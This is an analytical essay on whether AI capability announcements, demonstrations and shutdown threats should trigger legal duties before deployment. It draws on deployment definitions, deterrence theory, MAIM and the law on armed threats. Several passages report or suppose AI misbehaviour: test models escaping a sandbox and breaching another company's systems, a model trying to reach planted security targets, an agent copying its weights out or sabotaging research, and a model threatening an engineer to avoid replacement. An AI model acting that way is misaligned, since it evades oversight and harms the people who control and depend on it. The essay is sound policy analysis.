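# Should threats and displays of capability trigger legal duties for frontier AI before deployment?

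## What counts as deployment, and what can happen before it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build these models. The European Union's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California and New York enacted laws on frontier models later that year. Most duties under these rules begin when a developer makes a model available to outsiders.

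A developer, or a state with its own models, can affect other people without releasing a new model. It can announce what an unreleased model can do, publish work that the model produced, or threaten to switch off a model that others rely on. Whether such acts should trigger legal duties before deployment depends first on what "deployment" means, because the word has two uses.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines deployment narrowly, as the act of releasing AI systems as standalone models, applications or services. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use the word more widely in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, to include internal deployment, in which a developer makes a system available exclusively to its own organisation. Kwon and Casper (2026) adopt nearly the same definition of internal deployment in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, but add that the system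 must already be performing tasks, which separates it from a model still under development. External deployment, or release, means making a model available to people outside the developer, by selling it, providing access through an interface or publishing it.

"Before deployment" could mean before any outsider gets the model, or before the developer's own staff do real work with it. The gap between those two moments may be long. Stix and colleagues think developers will probably keep a growing number of systems, especially the most capable, for internal use only. They add that a system could stay internal for its whole working life, in which case a duty tied to release would never begin.

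### One model from training to release

OpenAI wrote publicly about its model GPT-6 Astra several times before releasing it in September 2026, which makes Astra a convenient model to follow.

In training, a developer adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised processors at a site in Texas, in its largest training run up to then, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only the researchers and engineers working on a model can see it at this point. OpenAI calls this the research stage in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November. The company now says frontier training should run without live internet access, inside sandboxes (closed computing environments that limit what a program can reach), and it requires a safety review before a model moves on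 to wider use.

Internal testing overlaps with training, because developers can test checkpoints (saved copies of a model) while training continues. They do this partly to find out whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's own safety framework demands extra precautions. OpenAI's framework has a cybersecurity threshold named Critical. A model meets it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one such test, on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. No customer could use Astra at the time, but during the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws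 that mattered to the security of people outside OpenAI. OpenAI began reporting them to V8's maintainers.

Some outsiders see models at this stage. OpenAI planned to test Astra with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI named four independent evaluators that would get access to its internal systems, and that one of them, Apollo Research, was to examine selected models, including some not yet public. Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* classes such access as "closed development" as long as the outsiders are few and are there to test.

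Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for practical work. The version they use may differ from the later public version. Kwon and Casper report that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to read private code or launch training runs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions an evaluation that could block Astra and similar models from internal use if they did not behave as intended. OpenAI did not say in its posts of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September when staff began working with Astra. There may have been no specific date, since, as Kwon and Casper point out, a model can move gradually from experiment to daily reliance "without a moment that clearly constitutes 'deployment.'"

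An announcement can come at any stage because it tells people about a model without changing who has access to it. OpenAI announced Astra on 7 August, almost four weeks before release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company told the public that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached it.

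On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations in an access programme, but not to the public. Axios reported that OpenAI promised access "in the coming days" to paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers, and reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers.

Public release is the last stage, and it takes two forms. With hosted access, which OpenAI planned for Astra, users send requests to the model but don't receive its weights. With open access, the developer publishes the weights and users run their own copies. Partnership on AI notes that after an open release, the original developer effectively can't decommission the systems that others build. The developer therefore has little that it could threaten to shut down.

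### Three events and three duties

A capability signal is a statement or act that leads others to believe that a developer or state has a certain AI capability. It is a demonstration if the developer backs it with results that others can inspect but does not give others access to the model. A shutdown threat is a threat to switch off, withdraw or disable an AI model or service that others rely on. Like other threats, it communicates an intention to harm someone, usually if they do not comply with a demand.

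The law could respond to any of these with disclosure (information for the public), notification (information for an authority, often in confidence) or a limit (a restriction on training, using, sharing or releasing a model). The trigger is the event that brings the duty into force. Disclosure and notification can cover the same facts. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out a single framework, covering capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, that a developer could use for public documents or for private reports to regulators.

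A single case can combine a capability signal with disclosure, notice and a limit, so it is hard to assign disclosure to boasts and limits to threats. OpenAI's statement of 7 August both signalled a capability and disclosed it. The company also notified the government. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the planned delay. OpenAI also limited itself by pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and it later reported that a significant number of training and evaluation workloads were still on hold. The public statement warned people who might need to defend their systems, the notice let officials know what to expect, and the pause reduced the danger from the model whether or not anybody had heard of it. Because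 these purposes differ, making all three steps compulsory requires a separate argument for each.

A company can also demonstrate a model's capability before releasing it. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had resisted proof for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check a published proof without access to the model, so a duty to disclose the result would add nothing. A duty to notify an authority might add something, because the authority could then ask whether the model is equally good at finding flaws in software, which the proof does not show. Any case for a limit would have to rest on the answer, since the proof harms nobody.

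Suppose a developer threatens to shut off the model that a group of hospitals uses to schedule surgery unless they sign a more expensive contract. Publishing the threat might alarm patients and strengthen the developer's hand. Notifying a health authority would give it time to arrange a substitute. Limiting the developer's next release would punish the developer without helping the hospitals. The hospitals need the developer to have a duty to keep the service running, but a broad duty of that sort could stop a developer from switching off a model it had found to be dangerous. Because the hospitals can depend only on a model they already have, the threat comes after that model's release, though it may come before the release of the next one.

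All three events are acts of people and institutions. A model under test may also produce a threatening message, for instance to an engineer who is about to replace it. That is a safety incident, which raises the question of whether the developer has the model under control, not a decision by a company or government to put pressure on someone.

### Why rules attach to release

Kwon and Casper trace the focus on release to product law. A manufacturer develops a product before selling it, and the danger arises when customers use it, so legal obligations begin when the product enters the market. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post from METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, lists examples such as crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices. In these cases the consumer is the person mainly at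 risk, so testing before sale is early enough to protect them.

Another reason, a practical one, is that release is easy to observe. Once a model is on the market, regulators can learn about it from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, whatever the developer tells them. Internal deployment gives them none of these sources. Kwon and Casper describe the resulting circular problem, in which a regulator can demand information only from a developer it knows the law covers, but needs some of that information, such as the computing power used in training, to know whether the law covers the developer. In the European Union, whether the AI Act covers internal deployment at all "remains an open question", according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

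There is a better reason to focus on release than Kwon and Casper suggest when they call the product-law assumptions "inherited". Outsiders can observe a release, and if they cannot see what triggers a duty, the duty depends on the honesty of the party it binds. Kwon and Casper's own alternatives run into this difficulty. A rule that applied once an organisation relied on a system for consequential work would target the right systems, but regulators could not easily verify what developers reported. A ceiling on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, though it might not track the danger.

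Earlier oversight is possible despite both difficulties. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and to drug companies, which must submit trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing. For AI, annawang (2026) proposes a waiting period in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, with an auditor, and could use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The auditor would have a dated record of a model that had not left the company, but would still need some way to detect other uses during the waiting period.

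Like releases, a company's public claims about a model are attractive as triggers because a regulator can learn of them without sending an inspector.

### Harm before release

METR argued in its post that the comparison with consumer products fails because a developer can endanger people who never bought anything, merely by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. It described three ways this could happen.

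The first is theft. Someone who steals a model's weights, or the methods needed to build a similar model, can use them to cause harm, and a safety test before release does little to prevent that. METR added that training is harder to undo than release through an interface. A developer can end customers' misuse of a hosted model by taking it offline, but the weights can still be stolen for as long as they exist and security is weak.

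Employees might also misuse a model for ideological or private ends, and a test done after internal use has begun cannot stop them. METR's remaining concern was loss of control. An AI agent, a model that carries out many steps of a task by itself, might pursue goals that nobody gave it. It might sabotage research, copy its own weights off the company's computers or recruit human supporters, and some of this could happen during training.

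METR considered tests before release probably necessary, but it also wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to secure the weights of existing models before building stronger ones. It asked them to publish how they decide when to scale up and how to handle risk, and it wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers so that the public could trust what they published. Its precedents were research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where security requirements apply long before deployment.

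When METR made this argument in January 2025, it cited no case in which theft, misuse by employees or loss of control had happened. There is now a case of loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then built a test that placed tempting security targets around very hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. OpenAI now accepts that unauthorised actions by a model are a danger during internal development as well as after release. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face breach is no evidence about theft or misuse by employees, and METR's argument about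 those two risks still rests on what thieves and insiders would have reason to do.

All three dangers come from having or using a model, whether or not the developer announces it. A developer that keeps quiet about a powerful model can still lose it to thieves, though METR concedes that secrecy gives some protection. METR's argument therefore supports duties before release that are triggered by training or internal use. METR separately objects to secrecy because people can prepare only for capabilities they know about. If people know that a model can produce photorealistic images of any scene, for example, they can treat images with suitable distrust. This is a reason for disclosure, and it applies most strongly to a developer that has announced nothing. To justify a duty triggered by an announcement, one would have to show that the announcement itself affects other people or that it is good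 evidence of a model that warrants the duty anyway.

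## How can a model that nobody outside can use still change what others do?

People outside a company cannot run its unreleased model, but they can act on what they believe about it. The maker of a web browser might move engineers to security work because it expects attackers to have better tools within months. A foreign government might speed up its own AI programme, or consider sabotaging the one that worries it. How outsiders respond depends on what they have heard, whether they believe it, and what they expect the model's owner to do next.

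### Threats, warnings, boasts and demonstrations

Three tests help sort what developers and states say about their models: whether the speaker announces a harm, controls whether it happens, and attaches a demand.

Suppose an unreleased model finds a flaw in a hospital's software. If the developer says it will publish the flaw unless the hospital buys its security service, it is making a threat, because it controls the harm it announces and attaches a demand. (The law on armed threats uses its own definition.) If the developer says that criminals will probably find the flaw within months, it is giving a warning, because it does not control the harm. If it says only that its model finds flaws better than any other, it is boasting, because it announces no harm. A demonstration differs from a boast in the evidence provided, not in harm, control or demands, so a developer can demonstrate a capability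 while warning or threatening.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 is harder to classify. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the unreleased model had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could also exploit such flaws when a user directed it to. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

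The announcement passes the test of harm, because Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It mostly fails the test of control, because Anthropic expected the damage to come from other people once similar capabilities had spread to them. Anthropic also made no demand; it invited other developers to join its project but announced no penalty for refusing. On these tests the announcement was a warning. It was also a demonstration, because Anthropic had already reported flaws that software maintainers had fixed.

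Anthropic does have control over part of the harm it warned about. It decides who can use Mythos Preview and how well to guard it, and Carlini and colleagues say that attackers could gain the advantage in the short term if frontier developers release such models carelessly.

Foreign governments may also draw different conclusions than software maintainers do. Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, and that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. This was not a threat, since Anthropic expressed no intention to attack anyone, but a rival government might conclude that the United States will soon have the capability too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing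 program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

Mythos drew responses before it was generally available. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a policy research group, urged policymakers to treat the model and the trend behind it as a national security risk that required urgent action.

### Why anyone should believe it

Claims are easy to make, so a listener needs some reason to believe them. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines one such reason, the costly signal. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action that exposes the sender to political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down or breaks its word.

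CSET describes four kinds of costly signal. A sender ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break, such as a promise to test its models. It pays a sunk cost at the start, for example by building test facilities. It takes on installment costs when it agrees to keep paying later, for example for continuing verification of its AI systems. It pays a reducible cost now but can recover part of it later, depending on how it behaves. Patell and Guest give the example of a state that builds bomb shelters, which cost money immediately but reduce its losses if it goes to war.

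CSET's definition suits tied hands better than sunk costs, because sunk money is lost whether or not the sender keeps its word. Both kinds of signal work only if a bluffer would lose more by sending them than an honest sender would, since a listener learns nothing from a signal that either would willingly send.

More than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues conceded that withholding them made some of their claims hard to verify. For several of the flaws they published a hash, the same kind of digital fingerprint that annawang would have developers file for a model's weights. They promised to publish the underlying document no later than 135 days after reporting each flaw. Anyone can then compute its fingerprint and check that the text has not changed since April. This constrains Anthropic, because a missing or altered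 document would embarrass it. Until then, a hash shows only that the company has committed itself to some document, and the flaw described in it might be trivial.

Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. This is weaker evidence, because a company looking for customers might well offer a free trial, and Anthropic planned to charge the participants afterwards. An outside evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, is more useful. It found "a step up over previous frontier models", according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

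Claims about ability are easier to prove than claims about intention, because no developer or government can show others what it will intend in the future. A string of previously unknown flaws in well-tested software is evidence of a capable model, since a developer with a weak model can't readily produce one, although it could hire human experts to find a few flaws.

### How a demonstration can use up the capability

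A secret way into an enemy's computers, unlike a new tank, may stop working once the enemy learns about it, because the enemy can close it. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) call capabilities of this sort clandestine and argue that a state can't deter anybody with one it keeps secret. If the state merely claims to have the capability, its rival may not believe it, and if it proves the claim, its rival may find a countermeasure. In the 1960s, American forces were very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and American leaders kept quiet about it. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability.

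Green and Long argue that a government deciding whether to reveal a capability should ask whether it is unique and how easily the rival could counter it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme for disrupting Soviet command systems. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States had good reason to keep the programme secret. In 1983, by contrast, it published intercepts of Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The interception method was not unique, and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their procedures. Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal*, similarly concludes that in peacetime competition states are more likely to reveal a capability that others could duplicate and that the rival may struggle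 to counter.

States and developers can reveal a capability while concealing how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that concealing and revealing are not alternatives, since a navy can show that it can hit ships at long range and still hide how its missiles find them. Green and Long themselves describe how the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about the technology. A developer can do something similar without deception by using a hash to commit to details that it reveals later.

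An AI model that finds flaws also differs from the submarine case. Once a maintainer fixes a flaw, its exploit loses most of its value, but the model can look for another flaw. A developer can therefore demonstrate its model many times, giving up one exploit each time. Anthropic benefited even from giving up the exploits, because it wanted maintainers to fix the flaws. An intelligence agency that planned to use the flaws would have lost something by reporting them.

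Reporting flaws is some evidence of defensive intentions as well as of ability. The evidence is limited because an owner with thousands of flaws could report most of them and keep the most useful ones secret without outsiders knowing.

### Why a state might prefer war now

A state starts a preventive war because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Patell and Guest credit the political scientist Robert Powell with the standard account of how such a war can start even when both sides know everything about each other.

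Two states divide 1 unit of benefit in every period, and both value a unit in the next period at 0.9 of a unit now. One state is about to get a powerful AI system, and the other is in relative decline. If the declining state fights now, it can secure 0.4 per period from then on, which is worth 0.4 / (1 − 0.9), or 4 in total.

If the declining state stays at peace, the most its rival can offer this period is the whole unit. From the next period the rival has the AI and could win a war easily, so it has no reason to leave the declining state more than 0.2 per period. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.8 to the declining state, which is less than it expects from war.

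Both states could do better than war. If the rival promised to leave the declining state one third of a unit in every later period, peace would be worth 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4 to the declining state, the same as war, and anything above a third would make peace the better choice. At exactly a third, the rival would keep two thirds in each later period, worth 6 today, and it would agree to that if war would bring it only 4. But once the rival has the AI, it can take 0.8 per period instead of two thirds, and the declining state knows this in advance. More information would not help, because neither side has misunderstood anything, so the rival needs a way to bind itself to its promise.

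The result depends heavily on the numbers. If war left the declining state with less than 0.28 per period, it would choose peace even on the bad terms, and a war between nuclear powers could leave it with much less. The model also assumes that the attack succeeds and that the rival's advantage lasts forever. In the late 1940s, the United States could see its atomic monopoly ending, but it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building a bomb.

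The declining state may also doubt that the AI will arrive, or that it will matter so much. If it gives the shift a probability of p, and the two states would otherwise go on sharing equally, the best peaceful offer is worth 1 + 9 × (0.2p + 0.5(1 − p)), or 5.5 − 2.7p. War is still worth 4, so the declining state now attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than about 56% likely.

### Could the stronger state bind itself?

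Patell and Guest ask how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it had an advantage that let it do so. They doubt such an advantage is possible but think rival governments might fear it anyway.

Most of the costly signals work badly here. An aggressive state has more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a war while it is still vulnerable, so it would willingly incur sunk or installment costs to look peaceful. A public promise binds the government only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds what the government could gain by doing so. In the example above, the rival gains 0.8 − 2/3 in every period by breaking its promise. Those gains are worth about 1.33 once it has the AI, so the penalty would have to be at least that large.

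Patell and Guest doubt that damage to reputation would be enough of a penalty. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments would have lost much of their power to retaliate. Intentions may also change, because new people take office or because those in office come to like having the power.

One of their proposals is to place something valuable in escrow. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This is a reducible cost, and unlike reputational damage, it doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval. But it is hard to say how many chips would be enough, since powerful AI might create so much wealth that losing them would matter little. An aggressive United States might also take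 them back by force.

Patell and Guest also consider ways to make an attack impossible rather than expensive. Developers could build AI systems that refuse to help threaten another country's survival, or the military could adopt weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to believe that the known systems had these limits and that there were no secret systems without them. Neither is easy to verify, and Patell and Guest say that ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

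Their more immediate proposals are modest and include sustained diplomacy, respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and a stronger role for Congress before the use of force. They don't think any one of these measures would satisfy a rival certain of both American superiority and hostility. They expect restraint to work better when the rival is unsure, because the United States then only has to reduce the rival's fear, not remove it. In the numerical example, that means lowering p, or the losses the rival expects, below the point at which war looks better.

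Some of these reassurances could backfire. Patell and Guest suggest tighter congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI, but they note that new rules for such weapons could signal that the weapons are coming. They think the benefit probably outweighs this risk because the rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

### Deterring a rival's project with sabotage

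In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how rivals could deter the state that is ahead in developing superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. The argument is that no state will make the bid because each expects this response. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could still retaliate.

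MAIM depends on a threat that meets all three tests. A state announces a harm that it controls and demands that its rival stop or limit an AI project. The target may be a model that no outsider has used, perhaps one whose training isn't finished.

In the numerical example, sabotage is a way of fighting now with smaller losses than war. That makes the threat easier to believe, but it also means a state would carry it out when less afraid. If sabotage were worth 4.5 to the declining state, compared with 4 for war, the state would act once it thought the shift was more than 37% likely, and mistakes about the rival's progress would become more dangerous.

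AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't observe one another's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. A state may miss a rival's breakthrough and make its threat too late, or attack needlessly over a breakthrough that hasn't happened. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the red lines are unclear and that sabotage may not stop the work. The doubt about sabotage weakens the case for war as well as for MAIM, since a state gains little from an attack if the project resumes a few months later.

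Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states can learn about each other's projects through espionage, inspections and AI-assisted verification. But inspections need the consent of the inspected state, and Patell and Guest regard the verification technology as immature. A spy can report what a project has achieved but can't prove that nothing else is hidden. These methods would give states some information, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't show that states would learn of a breakthrough in time or avoid false alarms.

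Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal on other grounds in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if they saw a rival's project as an imminent danger to their survival, so it is more useful to ask how to make the situation stable. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja treat mutual distrust as fixed and never consider whether a state could earn some trust by showing restraint.

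### When disclosure calms and when it provokes

The effect of disclosure depends partly on what the rival believed before. In the example of the declining state, a credible disclosure that lowers its estimate of the shift's likelihood from 80% to 30% removes its reason to attack, but an equally honest disclosure that raises the estimate from 30% to 80% gives it one. Exaggeration is dangerous because it can also raise that estimate, even when the developer only wants to impress investors.

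Disclosure reduces fear most reliably when the people who receive it can use it to protect themselves. A software maintainer who learns of a flaw can fix it, and the capability then matters less to everyone. Disclosure can also help among rival states when one has misjudged another's abilities or intentions, if the evidence is credible. It works badly when the feared advantage is real, the rival still has time to attack, and the model's owner can't commit itself to restraint. Better information about the model would then only confirm the fear, so a government would have to disclose a limit already in force on its own behaviour, such as chips held in escrow.

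Some states might want to provoke a reaction from competitors. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken describes how a state can reveal part of a capability so that competitors spend money defending against something they only partly understand.

The effects of a legal duty to disclose therefore depend on who receives the information. A public disclosure reaches both the maintainers who need to fix their software and the governments that might feel threatened. A confidential notice to the developer's own government avoids informing the rival directly. But if the rival knows that such notices are compulsory, it may become more confident that the developer's government also has the model at its disposal.

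## What do the laws on armed threats forbid before a weapon is used?

International law and criminal law both have rules about showing or mentioning a weapon without using it. The United Nations Charter prohibits certain threats between states. In the United States, federal statutes lengthen a robber's sentence for displaying a gun and make it a crime to demand money by threatening to damage a computer. These rules can inform proposals for legal duties that begin with a threat or display of AI capability, because they attach consequences to a weapon before it has hurt anybody.

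Not all of the rules define a threat by the tests of harm, control and demand. Several require no demand, and some apply only if the speaker threatens to do something illegal.

### Threats between states

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states from using or threatening force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The Charter does not define a threat. It permits self-defence if an armed attack occurs and allows the Security Council to take military action.

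The International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's main court, set out a test in an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits a state to use such weapons or threaten to use them. The judges pointed out that the UN Charter's rules on force apply to any weapon, so their test can also apply to weapons that did not exist in 1996.

Under the test in paragraph 47 of the opinion, a threat to use force is illegal if carrying it out would be illegal, for whatever reason. A state may therefore threaten to fire a missile at an invading army if doing so would be a necessary and proportionate defence, but it may not threaten to fire one to make a neighbour cancel a trade agreement. The Court gave similar examples of illegal threats, such as those made to obtain territory or to make another state "follow or not follow certain political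 or economic paths". Even the states that defended nuclear deterrence did not claim a right to threaten force that would be illegal to use.

Some states argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons was an unlawful threat. In paragraph 48, the Court agreed that possession may justify the inference that a state is prepared to use its weapons, and that deterrence works only if others find the intention to use them credible. But it did not conclude that possession was therefore illegal. It said that lawfulness depended on the particular use of force the state had in mind. The threat would be unlawful if that force would be directed against another state's territory or independence, or if even a defensive use would inevitably be unnecessary or disproportionate. A judge can't determine this when a state owns a weapon but has given no sign of what it would do with it.

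The International Court of Justice declined to rule on the policy of deterrence. It noted that a number of states had followed the policy during most of the Cold War and still did, and it counted this among the obstacles to a customary rule against nuclear weapons. A customary rule arises when states behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. The court concluded that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. The rule in paragraph 47 is therefore easy to state, but any doubt about whether using force would be legal also applies to threatening it.

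The Court had already considered a display of weapons in its *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949. In May 1946 Albanian coastal guns fired towards two British cruisers in the strait between Corfu and the mainland. Britain sent warships through again in October with their crews at action stations, and two of the ships hit mines, killing more than 40 sailors. The Court accepted that Britain wanted to show enough force to stop Albania from firing again. It still found that the passage did not violate Albanian sovereignty, because Britain was asserting a right of passage that Albania had wrongly denied, and the ships had kept their guns in the normal peacetime position. The Court held that Britain did violate Albanian sovereignty three weeks later, when its navy swept mines in Albanian waters without permission.

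The Court framed its decision in terms of sovereignty, so the case is only indirect evidence of what Article 2(4) means. But it suggests that a display can be lawful even if the state intends it to impress another state. The judges looked at the right Britain was asserting and how its ships behaved.

The Tallinn Manual applies the same approach to cyber operations. International legal experts wrote the manual at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, and it does not bind states. Rule 70 of the 2017 edition treats a threatened cyber operation as an unlawful threat if carrying it out would be an unlawful use of force. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation counts as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional use of force. Opening the gates of a dam by hacking its controls would probably count as force, but taking a ministry's website offline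 for an afternoon would not.

The experts concluded that a state does not make a threat merely by building up its ability to attack a rival's computers at a time of tension, however much this alarms the rival. They did consider it a threat if the state's leader announces that it will use the ability against the rival, even without a demand. They could not agree on whether such a statement is a threat when the state obviously lacks the means to do what it says.

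A government that announces what its AI could do to foreign computers, without saying it will do it, falls between the experts' two examples. In their view, a threat has to communicate an intention, expressly or by implication, so whether the announcement counts as a threat would depend on the context. It might be harmless at a trade fair but threatening during a border dispute. The Charter's obligations fall on states, so a company can't violate Article 2(4), but a government could if it used a company's model to threaten its neighbour.

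The Court's test poses a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They compare it to nuclear deterrence, but a nuclear power can describe its threat as a promise to defend itself after an attack, whereas sabotage would come before any attack. Bombing a data centre is a use of force, and training a model is not an armed attack, so a threat to bomb the data centre would normally be illegal under paragraph 47. It would also resemble the Court's example of forcing a state off an economic path. The threatening state might reply that an attack with the finished model was imminent, but governments disagree about whether the Charter allows a state to strike first in that case. A threat to spoil a training run with a covert cyberattack might escape Article 2(4), because the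 damage could be too small to count as force.

### When having a gun counts as using it

American criminal law specifies more precisely what someone must do with a weapon before it counts against them. Section 924(c) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2024) sets a minimum prison term of five years for anyone who uses or carries a gun during a federal crime of violence or drug trafficking, or possesses one to further such a crime. The minimum rises to seven years if the offender brandishes the gun and to ten if the offender fires it. The offender serves this term in addition to the sentence for the crime itself, which is why the Congressional Research Service, in *Federal Mandatory Minimum Sentencing* (2015), calls the provision a "tack-on".

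A crime of violence here means a felony that has the use, attempted use or threatened use of physical force as an element. The statute's text still includes a broader definition based on the risk of force, but the Supreme Court struck it down as too vague in 2019.

Until 1998 the statute covered only a person who "uses or carries" a gun, and courts disagreed about whether a drug dealer was using a gun that stayed in a cupboard. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Bailey v. United States* (1995), which covered two cases. In the first, police found cocaine in the passenger compartment of Roland Bailey's car and a loaded pistol in a bag in the locked boot. In the second, Candisha Robinson sold crack cocaine to an undercover officer, and police later found an unloaded, holstered pistol in a locked trunk in her bedroom, along with more crack. An appeals court had upheld both convictions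 because the guns were close to the drugs and within the defendants' reach.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that prosecutors had to show "active employment" of the gun. Firing it, hitting someone with it, trading it for drugs or displaying it would be enough. So would leaving it in plain view on a table during a sale, or referring to it to change how the crime unfolds. Storing the gun or hiding it nearby in case of trouble would not be enough.

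The justices reasoned partly from the wording that if "uses" included storage, Congress would have had no reason to add "carries". They also worried about where to draw the line, since a court would have to decide whether a hidden gun was close enough to reach, and whether it mattered if the defendant had put it there five minutes or a day earlier. One appeals judge had complained that his colleagues' approach punished mere "possession with a floating intent to use", and the Supreme Court agreed.

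The Court also discussed a homeowner who says he uses a gun to protect his house but has never had to use it. The first "use" means something like deterrence, since the gun protects the house by being there. The justices recognised this ordinary meaning but held that the statute did not cover it. A week later, Keeney (1995) explained the new requirement to all federal prosecutors on behalf of the Justice Department in the *Keeney Memorandum Re Bailey Decision*.

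Three years later, Congress amended the law through *Public Law 105-386* (1998), which kept "uses or carries" and added possession "in furtherance of" the crime. Prosecutors could then also charge a dealer who kept a gun at hand to guard his drugs but never showed it to anyone. The Act also introduced the higher minimum sentences for brandishing and firing. It defines brandishing as displaying a gun, or otherwise making its presence known to another person, in order to intimidate that person, whether or not the person can see it. A robber who pats a gun hidden under his coat and tells the cashier it is there could meet the definition.

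Under the amended statute, an offender who possesses a gun to further a crime is liable even without displaying it. Displaying it to intimidate someone increases the punishment. Merely having a gun near a crime is not enough for liability.

Another part of the same section, 924(d), lets the government seize and keep a gun before anyone has used it, if officials prove by clear and convincing evidence that someone intends to use it in one of several listed crimes. No one needs to have displayed the gun or threatened anybody with it. In the terms that apply to AI, this is a limit triggered by a proven intention to commit a crime.

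### What the speaker must know

People can frighten others with a display or statement without meaning to. The U.S. Constitution protects most speech, but not "true threats", which are statements conveying that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence. The Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerned a man who sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a local singer between 2014 and 2016. The Colorado courts convicted him of stalking because a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening.

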